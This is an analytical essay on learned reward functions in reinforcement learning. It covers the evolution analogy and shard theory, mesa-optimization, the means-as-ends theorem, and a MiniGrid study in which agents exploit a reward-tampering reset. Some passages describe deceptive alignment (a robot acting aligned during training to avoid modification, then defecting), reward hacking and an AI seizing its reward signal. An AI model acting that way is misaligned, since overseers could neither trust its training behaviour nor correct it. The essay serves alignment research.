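On the pessimistic reading of human evolution, training an AI system by some criterion gives us little reason to expect the system to care about that criterion. Even hundreds of millions of years of selection for reproductive success produced people who mostly don't want reproductive success as such. They use contraception, and few men are eager to donate to sperm banks.

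Evolution proves that an outer process can produce capable minds whose goals differ from its own criterion. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of the argument from evolution and accepts the weaker one. It treats fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not as selection's goal. Whether or not that distinction holds, a single history cannot show how often goals differ from outer criteria.

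The argument also leaves out the brain's reward system, which lies between evolution and behavior. Human brains have rewarded eating, company and sex, but never reproductive success itself, and until recently nobody had the concept of a gene. We should expect a learner to be indifferent to fitness if it was never rewarded for fitness and could not have represented it as a goal. The case is therefore better evidence about the gap between an outer objective and the reward it selects than about a system whose reward is the outer objective itself.

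Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who developed an approach to alignment called shard theory, draw a much more hopeful lesson. Pope first argued that human values result from two failures of inner alignment, because people do not pursue genetic fitness and most do not simply pursue the signals of their reward circuits. Since only humans have human values, inner alignment failure is the only process known to have produced them. Pope concludes that researchers should ask how to cause such a failure with acceptable results, as well as how to guard against one.

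Turner defended the argument in discussion and said that both of them wanted to understand how rewards form values within one lifetime and copy the parts of that process that matter, rather than imitate evolution and hope that human values would come out. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, similarly describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

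Pope describes a person's values as a compromise among many fairly simple circuits that favor different things. Each circuit tends to steer her towards situations where it will stay in use. Someone who has learned a lot about dogs has circuits for thinking about dogs, and these would steer her away from a future without dogs, even if something "better" replaced them. Turner imagines a person who grows up with the innate rewards for spiders and small furry animals swapped. He thinks this person and the original would get along mostly fine, and could agree to keep spiders in one place and rabbits in another. If values work like this, an error in the reward need not ruin everything, though it might if the agent maximized one precisely defined quantity.

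Pope's premise establishes less than it seems to. We approve of human values because we judge them by those same values, and any other species would presumably approve of its own for the same reason. A process that produced our values once would not necessarily produce similar ones again. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, for example, the same rules led to a reward for movement in some runs and a penalty for it in others.

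Pope and Turner can answer that they would design the reward rather than leave it to selection. But adults with broadly similar drives differ a good deal in what they value, including how much they care about strangers and animals. In Turner's own example, people with the same innate response to sugar develop a taste for lollipops or for chocolate, depending on which of the two they encountered. A designer who relied on this process would have to get the experiences right as well as the reward.

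It is also unclear whether people who refuse the drug have diverged from any objective of their reward circuits. Turner takes the objective of such a circuit to be its own activation. A critic in the same discussion objected that selection kept the signals that worked given how real animals responded to them, and that no animal was ever set up to maximize total reward. The formal definition of the optimal reward supports the critic's view, because a reward's score depends on what a particular, limited learner does with it. A reward can therefore be optimal even if maximizing it would be disastrous.

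Refusing the drug may also depend on conditions that hold for humans but not for every learner. Byrnes points out that people avoid addictive drugs because they know that taking one would give them a goal they do not currently want. Thinking about the drug does not make them addicted, so they can decide against it before trying it. A learner that tries every available action, as many reinforcement learning agents do early in training, would have taken the drug before it had any values that could lead it to refuse.

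Researchers can test the hopeful reading, which gives it one practical advantage over the pessimistic one. They can give agents a known reward, vary what the agents experience, and see what the agents then pursue. Human evolution does not allow that kind of experiment.

### An evaluator that outlives its usefulness

Simulation can at least show what happens when rewards evolve and agents learn from them. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning was possible with natural selection as the only feedback. Their agents live in a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each one has two small neural networks:

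- The action network turns what the agent senses into a movement. The agent inherits its initial weights, and learning changes them.
- The evaluation network turns the same input into a single number, which represents how good the situation is. The agent inherits these weights too, but they stay the same for life.

If the evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after a step north, the agent becomes more likely to go north in similar situations, and if it falls, less likely. The evaluator rates states as a value function does, but learning never changes it, so it belongs with inherited rewards. Agents whose evaluators guided their learning well lived longer and left more offspring; the experimenters did not score the evaluators.

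Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. They published no statistical tests, however, and left out many of the settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each type of agent, stopping every trial after 2,000 steps:

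| Neural agents | Average survival of the population, in steps | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Neither, with fixed weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement, no network | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Combining evolution and learning came first again, but it beat learning alone by only about 60 steps. Populations that evolved without learning did slightly worse than agents that moved at random. Selection may need more than 2,000 steps. Either way, these trials are much better evidence for the value of learning than for that of an evolved evaluator.

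In a separate case study, Ackley and Littman let one well-adapted population run far beyond the original time limit, until it died out. They connect its long success with the Baldwin effect. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive to reproduce, which gives selection time to favour animals born with more and more of that behaviour. Over many generations, instinct can replace learning, even though no animal inherits what its parents learned.

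They connect the extinction with an effect they call shielding, and the design of the agents suggests how it could arise. At first, newborns do not know to approach plants. Those whose evaluators rate plants highly learn to do so, and the others tend to starve, so selection keeps the evaluator accurate. Suppose the action network then evolves until newborns approach plants without having to learn. An agent with a faulty evaluator now eats well too, at least while it is young. Good instincts thus partly shield the evaluator from selection, and mutations build up in it. But the agents still learn from the evaluator, so a faulty one could gradually train them out of their good instincts, or teach them the wrong things when conditions change and they need to learn again.

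On this account, an outer objective maintains a reward only as far as performance still depends on it, so a reward can deteriorate while the agent continues to behave well. The search over the forager's rewards avoids this problem by starting each lifetime with a nearly blank table, so an agent has to learn from the beginning under every candidate reward. The risk is greater when agents start with skills they did not get from the current reward. In Zheng and colleagues' method, for instance, the policy carries over from one reward update to the next. Once the policy is close to the best available, small changes to it hardly affect the extrinsic return, and the outer gradient provides little information about whether a beginner could still learn from the reward.

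Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that Ackley and Littman had made the evaluator's task fairly easy. Its inputs included the agent's own health and energy, which determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether evolution could find a useful reward without such inputs, so they gave their agents only the number of the current state, written as four binary digits. In one of their worlds, each of the four actions flips one digit. A state with two 1s adds one point to fitness, a state with three or four 1s subtracts one, and the rest add nothing. Since the agent has to flip a digit at every step, it does best by alternating between states with one 1 and states with two.

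In some of their worlds, populations evolved reward systems that reflected the fitness consequences of actions fairly accurately. These systems were also systematically distorted, often in ways that made good behaviour more likely. In the world of flipping digits, for example, states with no 1s and states with a single 1 both add nothing to fitness, but only the latter are one step away from a state with two 1s. A reward that overrated the single 1 would therefore help guide an agent that looks only one step ahead.

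### Where the comparison breaks down

Designers can inspect a learned reward in ways that nobody can yet inspect the hypothalamus. Singh and colleagues could print the winning reward function as a short list of numbers, and language models write reward functions as code. Designers can therefore spot some faults before any agent learns from the reward. Inspection helps less when the reward is a large neural network, and a reader could misinterpret even the worm forager's two weights.

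Designers also choose the selection environments. Human drives evolved without modern contraception, so selection could not favour people whose drives took account of it. Engineers can include situations in the search where they suspect a reward will diverge from its outer objective, though this only covers the situations they anticipate.

Natural selection cannot correct an individual during its life. A couple who use contraception may leave fewer descendants, but nothing adjusts their drives in response. Developers, by contrast, can watch an agent, change its reward halfway through training, or stop the run. They can also repeat the process with different random numbers to see which features of the reward recur, while human evolution happened only once.

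The comparison is also weak because selection shaped more than rewards. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that evolution gradually makes a species less dependent on reward. A mutation lets some other information influence how the animal learns, and selection keeps the resulting bias if it is useful. Over many such steps, the animals come to learn what matters to their species much faster than they could from reward alone. If this is right, people's values depend partly on inherited ways of learning as well as on drives. Copying the human reward system into a machine with a different learning rule might then produce values quite unlike human ones.

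Most of these differences give designers more influence than evolution had, but an AI system's access to its own reward may give them less. For almost all of human history, people had only crude ways to act on their own reward circuits, such as alcohol and other drugs. An AI system's reward may be an ordinary file on a computer, and a system that can write software might find it much easier to change. So the fact that most people lead reasonable lives without taking control of their reward is weak evidence about what such a system would do.

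## Does learning the reward reproduce the inner alignment problem?

The inner alignment problem arises because training selects systems by their behavior, and systems with different goals can behave the same way in training. A search over reward functions also selects its candidates by how agents behave, so the same problem can arise between the outer objective and the learned reward. But designers can do more about it there, because the learned reward is a separate component that they can test and replace.

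### Choosing by results

Hubinger and colleagues call a process that searches through possible models a base optimizer, and the criterion it uses the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected return. If the search produces a mesa-optimizer, the criterion by which that model chooses among its own possible actions or plans is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever the search happened to find that performed well in training. Two formulas summarize the relationship:

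θ∗ = arg max 𝔼[O_base(π_θ)], over all parameters θ

π_θ = arg max 𝔼[O_mesa(π | θ)], over all policies π

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters and π_θ for the policy it follows. In the first line, the base optimizer picks the parameters whose policy is best by the base objective. In the second, the model follows whichever policy is best by its mesa-objective, which is a simplification because a real model would make mistakes. The mesa-objective does not appear in the first line, so it affects the choice of parameters only through the policy it leads to.

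Singh and colleagues' optimal reward has the same structure. The search picks a reward by the fitness of the agent that learns from it, and never compares the reward function with the fitness function directly. But the two searches produce different things:

| | Mesa-objective | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the search chooses | All the model's parameters together | Only the reward; the learning rule stays the same |
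| What the search scores | The model's policy on the training data | The agent's lifetimes in the selection environments |
| Where the objective is afterwards | Somewhere in the parameters, if there is one | In a separate function that supplies the reward |
| How designers can change it | By training the model further, with no direct control over the result | By substituting another function and training an agent on it |

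Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa", from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta". They were not writing about learned rewards, and they set aside meta-optimizers, which improve a training process from above. An outer loop that picks rewards works at this meta level. The agent trained on those rewards may still become a mesa-optimizer, so one system can have both a learned reward and a mesa-objective that differs from it.

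Choosing models by their results can also leave information in the environment unused. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the base objective depends only on the lamp. A model whose objective is light and a model whose objective is button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same score. The ten-second delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but a search that compares only scores cannot use the delay to tell the two models apart.

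### Two rewards with the same score

The same thing can happen with rewards in a made-up version of the forager's world. The outer objective counts meals. The search has two candidates, a meal reward that gives 1 for each meal and a box reward that gives 1 for each box opened. In the selection environment, every box contains food, which the agent eats as it opens the box. If we ignore the time it takes to learn, the agent can open ten boxes in a lifetime of 100 steps.

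In deployment, some boxes are empty. The empty boxes stand 2 steps apart and the full ones 10 steps apart, and a new agent learns from each reward there. Again ignoring learning time, the results are:

| Reward | Boxes opened in selection | Meals in selection | Boxes opened in deployment | Meals in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal reward | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Box reward | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

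The two candidate reward rules give the same reward at every step in the selection environment, so the agents' experiences are identical, and running the environment a thousand more times would not distinguish the rules. To tell them apart, a designer would have to include an empty box or read the rules.

There may be many such ties. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when many mesa-objectives do equally well in the training environment, most of them will match the base objective only there. A flexible space of rewards has the same problem. For example, a reward for lifting a lid, or for each box that becomes empty, would also have scored 10.

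The difference between the two rewards matters in deployment only if the system keeps learning or consults its reward function when it plans. Suppose the engineers stopped all learning after selection and moved the trained agents to the new world, and the agents did not consult a reward function when planning. If identical experiences had produced both agents, they would behave identically, whichever reward had trained them. Whether they went for food or for boxes would depend on what they had come to pursue, which is the ordinary inner alignment problem.

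### When the search favours the wrong reward

Suppose the boxes in the selection environment are alternately empty and full, and look alike from outside. An untrained agent takes 20 steps to find each box by chance. After receiving two rewards, it goes straight to the next box, which takes only 10 steps.

With the meal reward, the agent gets nothing for opening the first and third boxes, so it has to open four boxes to get its two rewards. This takes 80 steps and leaves time for two more boxes, for a total of six boxes and three meals. With the box reward, the agent has its two rewards after 40 steps and opens six more boxes in the remaining 60, for a total of eight boxes and four meals.

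The outer loop would now select the box reward, although the other candidate is an exact copy of the outer objective. The box reward scores higher only because the agent learns faster with it. In a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the scores would be 49 and 48, so the difference would hardly matter.

This is worse for the designer than the tie. When every box was full, the search might have picked the meal reward by luck. With alternating boxes, it consistently favors the box reward, and repeating the trials only reinforces that result. In deployment, an agent that has learned from this reward will still open empty boxes and go hungry.

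Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar pressure on mesa-objectives, which they call pre-computation. If the base optimizer has already found stand-in goals, or proxies, that are useful for the base objective, the model can pursue them directly and use its computation to make better plans. For example, a child who cared only about reproducing would have to work out why stubbing a toe matters to that goal. Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure to be stronger in complex environments, where pre-computation saves more work and there are more proxies to choose from.

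One of their examples goes wrong in the same way as the box reward. A cleaning robot tries to increase the number of times it has swept a dusty floor, which keeps floors clean in training. In deployment, it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

### How little weight on means can do harm

A search need not choose between paying only for meals and paying only for boxes. Suppose a reward pays 1 for a meal and a smaller amount, w, for opening any box. In the deployment world, empty boxes bring w every 2 steps and full ones bring 1 + w every 10. The agent does better by opening only empty boxes if

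w/2 > (1 + w)/10, which means w > 0.25

If the full boxes were 200 steps apart, any w above about 0.01 would be enough. A small reward for the means can therefore outweigh a large reward for the end if the agent can collect the small one much more often.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a result of this kind for a world with three states:

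| State | True reward per step | If the agent chooses "move" | If it chooses "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | It reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise remains | It remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | It goes to the terminal goal | It remains |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | It returns to the common state | It returns to the common state |

The agent's owner wants the highest average reward per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves completes a circuit in 102 steps on average, about 100 of which it spends waiting in the common state. Each circuit earns a reward of 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

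Marklund and colleagues consider a proxy reward that is correct except that it gives a reward of M/20, here 5, at the instrumental goal. A circuit then yields 105, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. This proxy has this effect only if ε is below 1/19, because otherwise the agent can return to the terminal goal often enough to make moving worthwhile.

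Their theorem covers proxies that mix the true reward r with V, the value of each state under the best policy:

proxy = (1 − β) r + β V

The weight β lies between 0 and 1, and the proxy may also differ by a constant or a positive scaling factor. Instrumental states have high values because good things follow from them. In the example, the instrumental goal is worth about 97 more than the common state, because the terminal goal is one step away. Setting V to 0 in the common state, a β of only 0.03 gives the instrumental goal a proxy reward of

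0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 = 1.94

The proxy reward for the terminal goal remains almost exactly 100. Under the proxy, moving now gives an average of 1.00 per step and staying gives 1.94, so a 3% weight on value is enough to produce the worst possible behaviour.

According to the theorem, if β never falls below some fixed β∗ > 0, then for a large enough M and a small enough ε, every policy that scores best on the proxy earns a true average of −1. The proof uses ε < β∗/3 and M > 9/β∗², so for β∗ = 0.03 it requires M > 10,000. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the example with M = 100 shows.

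Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make this world so sensitive. It has a highly rewarding state that the agent cannot visit often, and a state with a high value but a reward well below average that the agent can visit often. They expect similar trouble in other environments with both properties, but they have proved it only for this one. They also think their definition of mixing reward with value is probably too strict for real settings.

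Potential-based shaping could use the same values safely because it gives reward only for changes in value, whereas the harmful proxy gives reward for the state's value again at every step.

### Does the result apply to rewards found by search?

The theorem applies most directly to rewards that engineers fit to people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste or may only want to be healthy, and fitting a reward to her choices can confuse the two. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people compare two single steps from the same state and judge them partly by the value of the state each leads to. The usual fitting method attributes the choice to immediate rewards. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, it produces a reward equal to V plus a constant. In the three-state world with ε = 0.01, this reward leads to the worst outcome whenever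 M is above about 1.01.

Something similar happened in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player must climb a ladder to get a key, but an agent trained on a reward learned from human preferences stopped at the top of the ladder. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) attributes this to the same confusion between reward and value. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that is rewarded for getting patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the therapist might keep asking for short periods of restraint without building up to longer ones.

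A search like the forager's has a protection that these methods lack, because it scores each reward by what an agent does after learning from it. If such a search ran in the three-state world with the true reward as its outer objective, a proxy that kept the agent at the instrumental goal would get the lowest possible score. The search would reject that proxy as long as the agents lived long enough to learn to stay at the instrumental goal.

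That protection fails if the opportunity to repeat the means exists only in deployment, as with the empty boxes. It may also fail if the agents in the selection environments are too limited to find the opportunity. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and it stops cleaning once it learns otherwise. A reward selected for a poor learner could likewise depend on that learner's mistakes and give bad results when designers give it to a more capable agent.

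### What designers can do with a separate reward

Designers can read a reward function that is a piece of code or a small table, but they have no equivalent way to inspect a mesa-objective. They would first have to establish that the model has one and then find it among the parameters.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest using this kind of separation against inner misalignment. Engineers would write the planning algorithm and train a separate model to predict the base objective. Training would then correct a bad prediction even if it led to good behaviour. With the alternating boxes, for example, a model that predicts one meal per box is wrong about every empty box. This method would therefore favour the meal reward, while selection by fitness favours the box reward. The designer would give up the faster learning that made the box reward score higher. When every box is full, both rewards give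 equally good predictions, so the tie remains.

When a reward is too complex to read, designers might train another system to look for faults in it. Hubinger and colleagues consider a similar proposal, in which a base optimizer selects models partly by examining their internals. They warn that the base optimizer may have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them, and that training it with a third optimizer "might result in the same problem at this second layer".

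Their most serious worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues the base objective during training just to avoid being modified. In their example, training rewards a robot for reaching the left corner of a grid, but the robot wants to reach the right corner as often as possible over five episodes. Only the first two episodes are training. If the robot goes right in the first episode, training changes its goal, and it reaches the right corner only once. If it goes left in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and goes right in the remaining three. The strategy works only for a model that has a goal extending beyond the next modification, knows what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end.

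A table of reward values cannot plan in this way, but an agent that learns from it might. The forager search trains a new agent for each candidate reward function, so no agent has a future under the next one to protect. In Zheng and colleagues' gradient method, the same policy continues while its reward function changes, so a far more capable agent in that position could in principle act to influence its next reward function. A language model that writes or judges rewards could also have goals of its own, and those goals could affect the rewards.

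### How many gaps are there?

For systems with a hand-written reward, Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem*, counts two possible gaps, one on either side of the reward function. A learned reward adds another, between the outer objective and the reward:

| Possible gap | Hand-written reward for meals | Reward learned by counting meals |
|---|---|---|
| Between the designer's intent and the criterion the designer writes | The reward ignores damage to the boxes | The outer objective ignores damage to the boxes |
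| Between the outer objective and the reward | None, because there is no separate outer objective | The search selects the box reward |
| Between the reward and the agent's goals | The agent comes to pursue corners, where the boxes have always stood | The same can happen |
| Total | Two | Three |

The number of gaps depends on how one describes the hand-written case. The engineers who worked on Gran Turismo wanted an agent that won races, but they rewarded it for progress around the track. Someone could count this as one gap between intent and reward, or as two, with an unwritten standard of success in between. Replacing such a reward with a learned one mostly leaves the gap between that standard and the reward to a search, which at least applies an explicit criterion, rather than creating a new gap. If the outer objective is itself the output of a trained model, there is another gap above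 the three.

More gaps do not necessarily mean a larger total error. Having an outer objective may narrow the first gap, because the objective does not have to guide learning. In Li and colleagues' experiments with robot hands, policies learned almost nothing from the success signal alone, so a designer writing a reward by hand would have needed to add guidance, at the risk of rewarding the wrong behavior. With a search, the designer could keep success as the criterion and leave the guidance to the learned reward.

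### Can a learned reward bring the agent's goals closer?

The learned reward may also narrow the gap between the reward and the goals the agent acquires. Agents can acquire the wrong goals when they misidentify what caused a reward. Byrnes compares this to a person who is punched by Tessa, mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, and becomes nervous around Jessa. Such mistakes are less likely when the reward immediately follows the relevant action than when it arrives much later. A search over reward functions can provide this immediate feedback by finding one that rewards intermediate steps, and the agent may then learn the intended connections before it settles on accidental ones.

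More frequent rewards still leave some ambiguity. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is easy to confuse with a penalty for getting caught. If the system is caught every time it lies, a thousand penalties distinguish the two no better than ten. Telling them apart requires feedback from situations in which they differ. The experiments with foragers and Atari agents also measured performance, which is not direct evidence that the agents' goals came closer to their rewards.

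Even if a learned reward narrows this gap, the system as a whole may not be better aligned. In a world of empty boxes, an agent that perfectly adopts the box reward will ignore food, while one that misunderstood the reward and came to pursue food would do what the designer wanted. Byrnes describes a more general dilemma. An agent that predicted its reward with complete accuracy would find it very appealing to take control of the reward signal, but an agent that predicts inaccurately is inner-misaligned by definition. He therefore judges a change in the agent's values by whether it brings the agent closer to the designer's intent, even if it makes the agent worse at predicting reward.

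Designers might try to get the benefit without the risk by rewarding the means to a goal early in training and removing that reward later. Byrnes expects this to be possible for curiosity, which he thinks a powerful learner may need at first but can eventually do without. However, designers may have to find the right time to remove the reward by trial and error, and he sees no good way to do that safely with systems that might be trying to deceive them. Removing the reward also does not immediately erase what the agent has learned from it.

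## Do selected rewards hold up outside the conditions that selected them?

A reward's score in a search is evidence only about the environments used to select it, and the example of the meal and box rewards showed how a winner could fail elsewhere. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University tested this by searching for rewards on two tasks, trying the winners on a third, and then retraining agents on one winner with an extra action that let them tamper with that reward. Metoyer committed the search protocol and the final tests to a public repository on 28 October 2026, before any search result existed, and the paper followed in November.

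### A reward built from four drives

The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. In both selection tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, the agent has to get a key and open a door. The reward depends on four generic events, none specific to keys: seeing a view that is new in the current episode, picking up an object, dropping an object, and toggling (changing the state of a door or opening a box).

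Each event relieves a need, represented by a number h between 0 and 1. The need starts every episode at 0.5, grows at a fixed refill rate (which may be zero), and falls when its event occurs. Together the needs make up a drive:

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

The reward at each step is the drop in V. If a weight w is negative, the agent loses reward by relieving that need. Each event has a weight, a relief and a refill rate, so a candidate reward has twelve parameters.

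The outer objective was the average success rate over all of training, or the area under the learning curve. It ranges from 0 to 1 and favours rewards that help agents learn quickly. The agents trained for about two million steps on the task's own reward plus the drive reward, using PPO, a common policy-gradient method.

Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidate rewards each. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, drew ten candidates at a time from a bell-shaped distribution and moved the distribution towards those that scored well. Random search drew all its candidates in advance. Training agents with every candidate on both tasks, using three random seeds per task, took 1,440 runs in total. Metoyer then retrained agents with the best three candidates from each search, using ten new seeds per task. These 120 additional runs determined which reward from each search went into the final tests.

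### Why the highest scores did not last

All three CMA-ES finalists did worse on the fresh seeds:

| Search | Candidate | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 113 (selected) | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random | 57 (selected) | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
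| Random | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to produce a fall like this, an effect known as the winner's curse. If ten rewards each have a true score of 0.60, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest of the ten scores will average about 0.75. If the experimenter measures the winner again, its new score will average 0.60, because the lucky error that helped it win does not carry over.

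CMA-ES may be especially prone to this. Its later candidates resemble its earlier successes, so many of them are about equally good, and which one scores highest depends largely on luck. But random search also picked its highest scorers, and the winner's curse alone would not make their scores rise. Metoyer suggests that some seeds may have been harder than others, since each batch of candidates shared a set of seeds and the finalists got new ones. The type of processor also affected the results slightly. The study did not test any of these explanations.

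The final tests measured both selected rewards again, with 20 new seeds per task. Averaged over the two selection tasks, the CMA-ES reward scored 0.593 and the random-search reward 0.581, so the order reversed once more. The 0.08 gap between them in the search was evidently mostly noise, the kind of error that new seeds can correct.

Random search may have kept up because only a few choices mattered. Across all the candidates, rewards did better when they had positive weights on pickups and toggles and when neither of the two needs refilled. A random draw has all four features with probability 1/16, so about seven of the 120 would.

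### Transfer to an unseen task

The third task, KeyCorridor, has several closed doors. The agent has to open a side room to find the key, then unlock another door to reach its target. The final tests compared the two selected rewards with the task reward alone, with a bonus for novel views, and with a set of drives that Metoyer designed by hand for an earlier paper. Each cell gives the mean area of the learning curve and, in brackets, how many of the 20 seeds solved the task, defined as reaching a success rate of at least 90% by the end of training.

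| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES reward | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Random-search reward | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Task reward alone | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Hand-designed drives | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

The CMA-ES reward transferred to KeyCorridor. Agents trained with it succeeded in almost half of their episodes over the course of training, while agents trained with the task reward alone hardly ever succeeded. The CMA-ES reward beat the task reward, the novelty bonus and the random-search reward in all three preregistered comparisons, but only four of its 20 seeds solved the task.

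The hand-designed drives solved KeyCorridor with every seed, but there they used task-specific events, counting only picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start. On UnlockPickup, where they used generic events, they did much worse than the CMA-ES reward. Metoyer suggests that on KeyCorridor the CMA-ES reward for a toggle goes to the first door the agent opens, which may be an unimportant one, so opening the locked door earns no toggle reward. The hand-designed drives reward opening only the locked door. However, their needs also refill, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of refilling from that of the task-specific events.

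Selection left open how much to reward pickups and whether to reward drops. Of the two selected rewards, the CMA-ES reward gives pickups a weight of 0.632 and rewards drops heavily, while the random-search reward gives pickups only 0.039 and slightly penalizes drops. No preregistered test found a difference between the two on the selection tasks, though this does not prove that they were equally good there. On the unseen task they differed by 0.159.

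### Why the reset paid

For the tampering test, new agents learned DoorKey from the CMA-ES reward, and half of them had a free reset action. In this tampering condition, MiniGrid's "done" action, which normally does nothing in this task, set all four needs to zero before the program calculated the reward. The agent could therefore tamper with the inputs to the reward function, but the formula stayed the same.

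Under this reward, a single pickup, drop or toggle empties its need, which then never refills. One new view also empties its need, but that one fills up again over about 258 steps. Emptying a need from its starting level of 0.5 pays its weight times 0.25. An agent that causes each event once therefore collects about

0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.64

Pressing the reset once at the start of an episode gives the agent the same 0.64 immediately. After that, picking up the key or opening the door earns nothing for the rest of the episode, so the agent also loses the guidance that made the reward useful.

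Metoyer had calculated this payoff beforehand and, because it was positive, predicted that learning would collapse. The mean area fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, and the number of seeds that solved the task fell from 20 to four. Agents with only the task reward had scored 0.286 in the other tests. The seeds differed, so the comparison is rough, but the selected reward with a reset seems to have been worse than no drive reward.

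Near the end of training, the agents pressed the reset on 7.9% of steps, compared with the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions. Pressing it more often could have gained them little, because they were already collecting 0.637 of the possible 0.640 per episode. Their actions also stayed much closer to random than those of agents without a reset.

### Solving the task still paid more

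The reset did not make it optimal to abandon the task. In the earlier paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) proved a limit on the total reward of this kind that an agent can get in an episode. As with potential-based shaping, almost all the terms cancel when the rewards are summed, leaving the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. When the weights are positive, the drive is never negative, so no sequence of events or resets can add up to more than the drive at the start. For the CMA-ES reward, that is 0.64. An agent that pressed the reset once and then solved DoorKey in 18 steps would get the 0.64 plus a task reward of about 0.97, or 1.61 in all.

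Metoyer had checked this for the hand-designed drives, whose limit is 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, at least one way of solving DoorKey with the reset available had a discounted return of 1.46 or more. But the agents solved the task with only two of 80 seeds when they had the reset, compared with 71 of 80 when they didn't. On a simpler version of KeyCorridor, they succeeded with none of 20 seeds with the reset and all 20 without it.

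The learner failed to find the better policy, even though that policy would have earned more reward. One likely reason is that an agent acting at random hits the reset within a few steps, long before it happens to fetch a key and open a door, and then has little incentive to discover the rest. Most of the agents never learned the task, rather than learning it and then abandoning it for the reset. Limiting how much reward a learner can get is therefore not enough to keep it from getting stuck on a shortcut.

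A penalty for each press of the reset restored learning. With the hand-designed drives, the agent solved DoorKey on one of 20 seeds with no penalty, three with a penalty of 0.01 and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would not be enough.

The same paper describes a shortcut that requires no tampering. When needs refill quickly, an agent can relieve the same need repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again. On DoorKey, agents in 18 of 20 seeds did this at a refill rate of 1/30 per step, and none did at 1/160. The later search allowed refill rates up to 1/20, so it could have tested rewards that allow this shortcut, and the reward it selected has no refill for pickups. Selection may have removed a weakness that agents could exploit during the search. It could not have done the same for the reset, which did not exist then.

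The evidence covers one unseen task. The tampering test included only one searched reward, in one grid world with one learning algorithm. The study is a preprint by one author. Preregistration makes it less likely that the paper reports only the favourable results, but it doesn't widen the range of conditions tested.

### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

An older experiment found another kind of transfer. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020; preprint 2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues extended a gradient method that some of them had published in 2018. The 2018 version optimized the reward for its effect one policy update ahead, within a single lifetime. The 2020 version used the extrinsic return over a whole lifetime of many episodes as the outer objective. Each lifetime began with a new, untrained agent that learned only from the learned reward.

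The reward was a recurrent neural network, so it could take into account everything that had happened so far in a lifetime, including past extrinsic rewards. It could therefore encourage an agent to try something once and then stop. The researchers ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times. A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, and calculating the gradient through all of them was infeasible, so the researchers calculated it through five updates and trained another network to estimate the extrinsic return still to come.

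In one of their worlds, a five-by-five room contains three objects, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one. Each lifetime lasts 50 episodes and starts with new values for the objects, drawn between −1 and 1 for A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C. The best plan is to try A and C once each, then go to the better one in every remaining episode. New agents trained with the learned reward followed almost exactly this plan, and the reward penalized B throughout.

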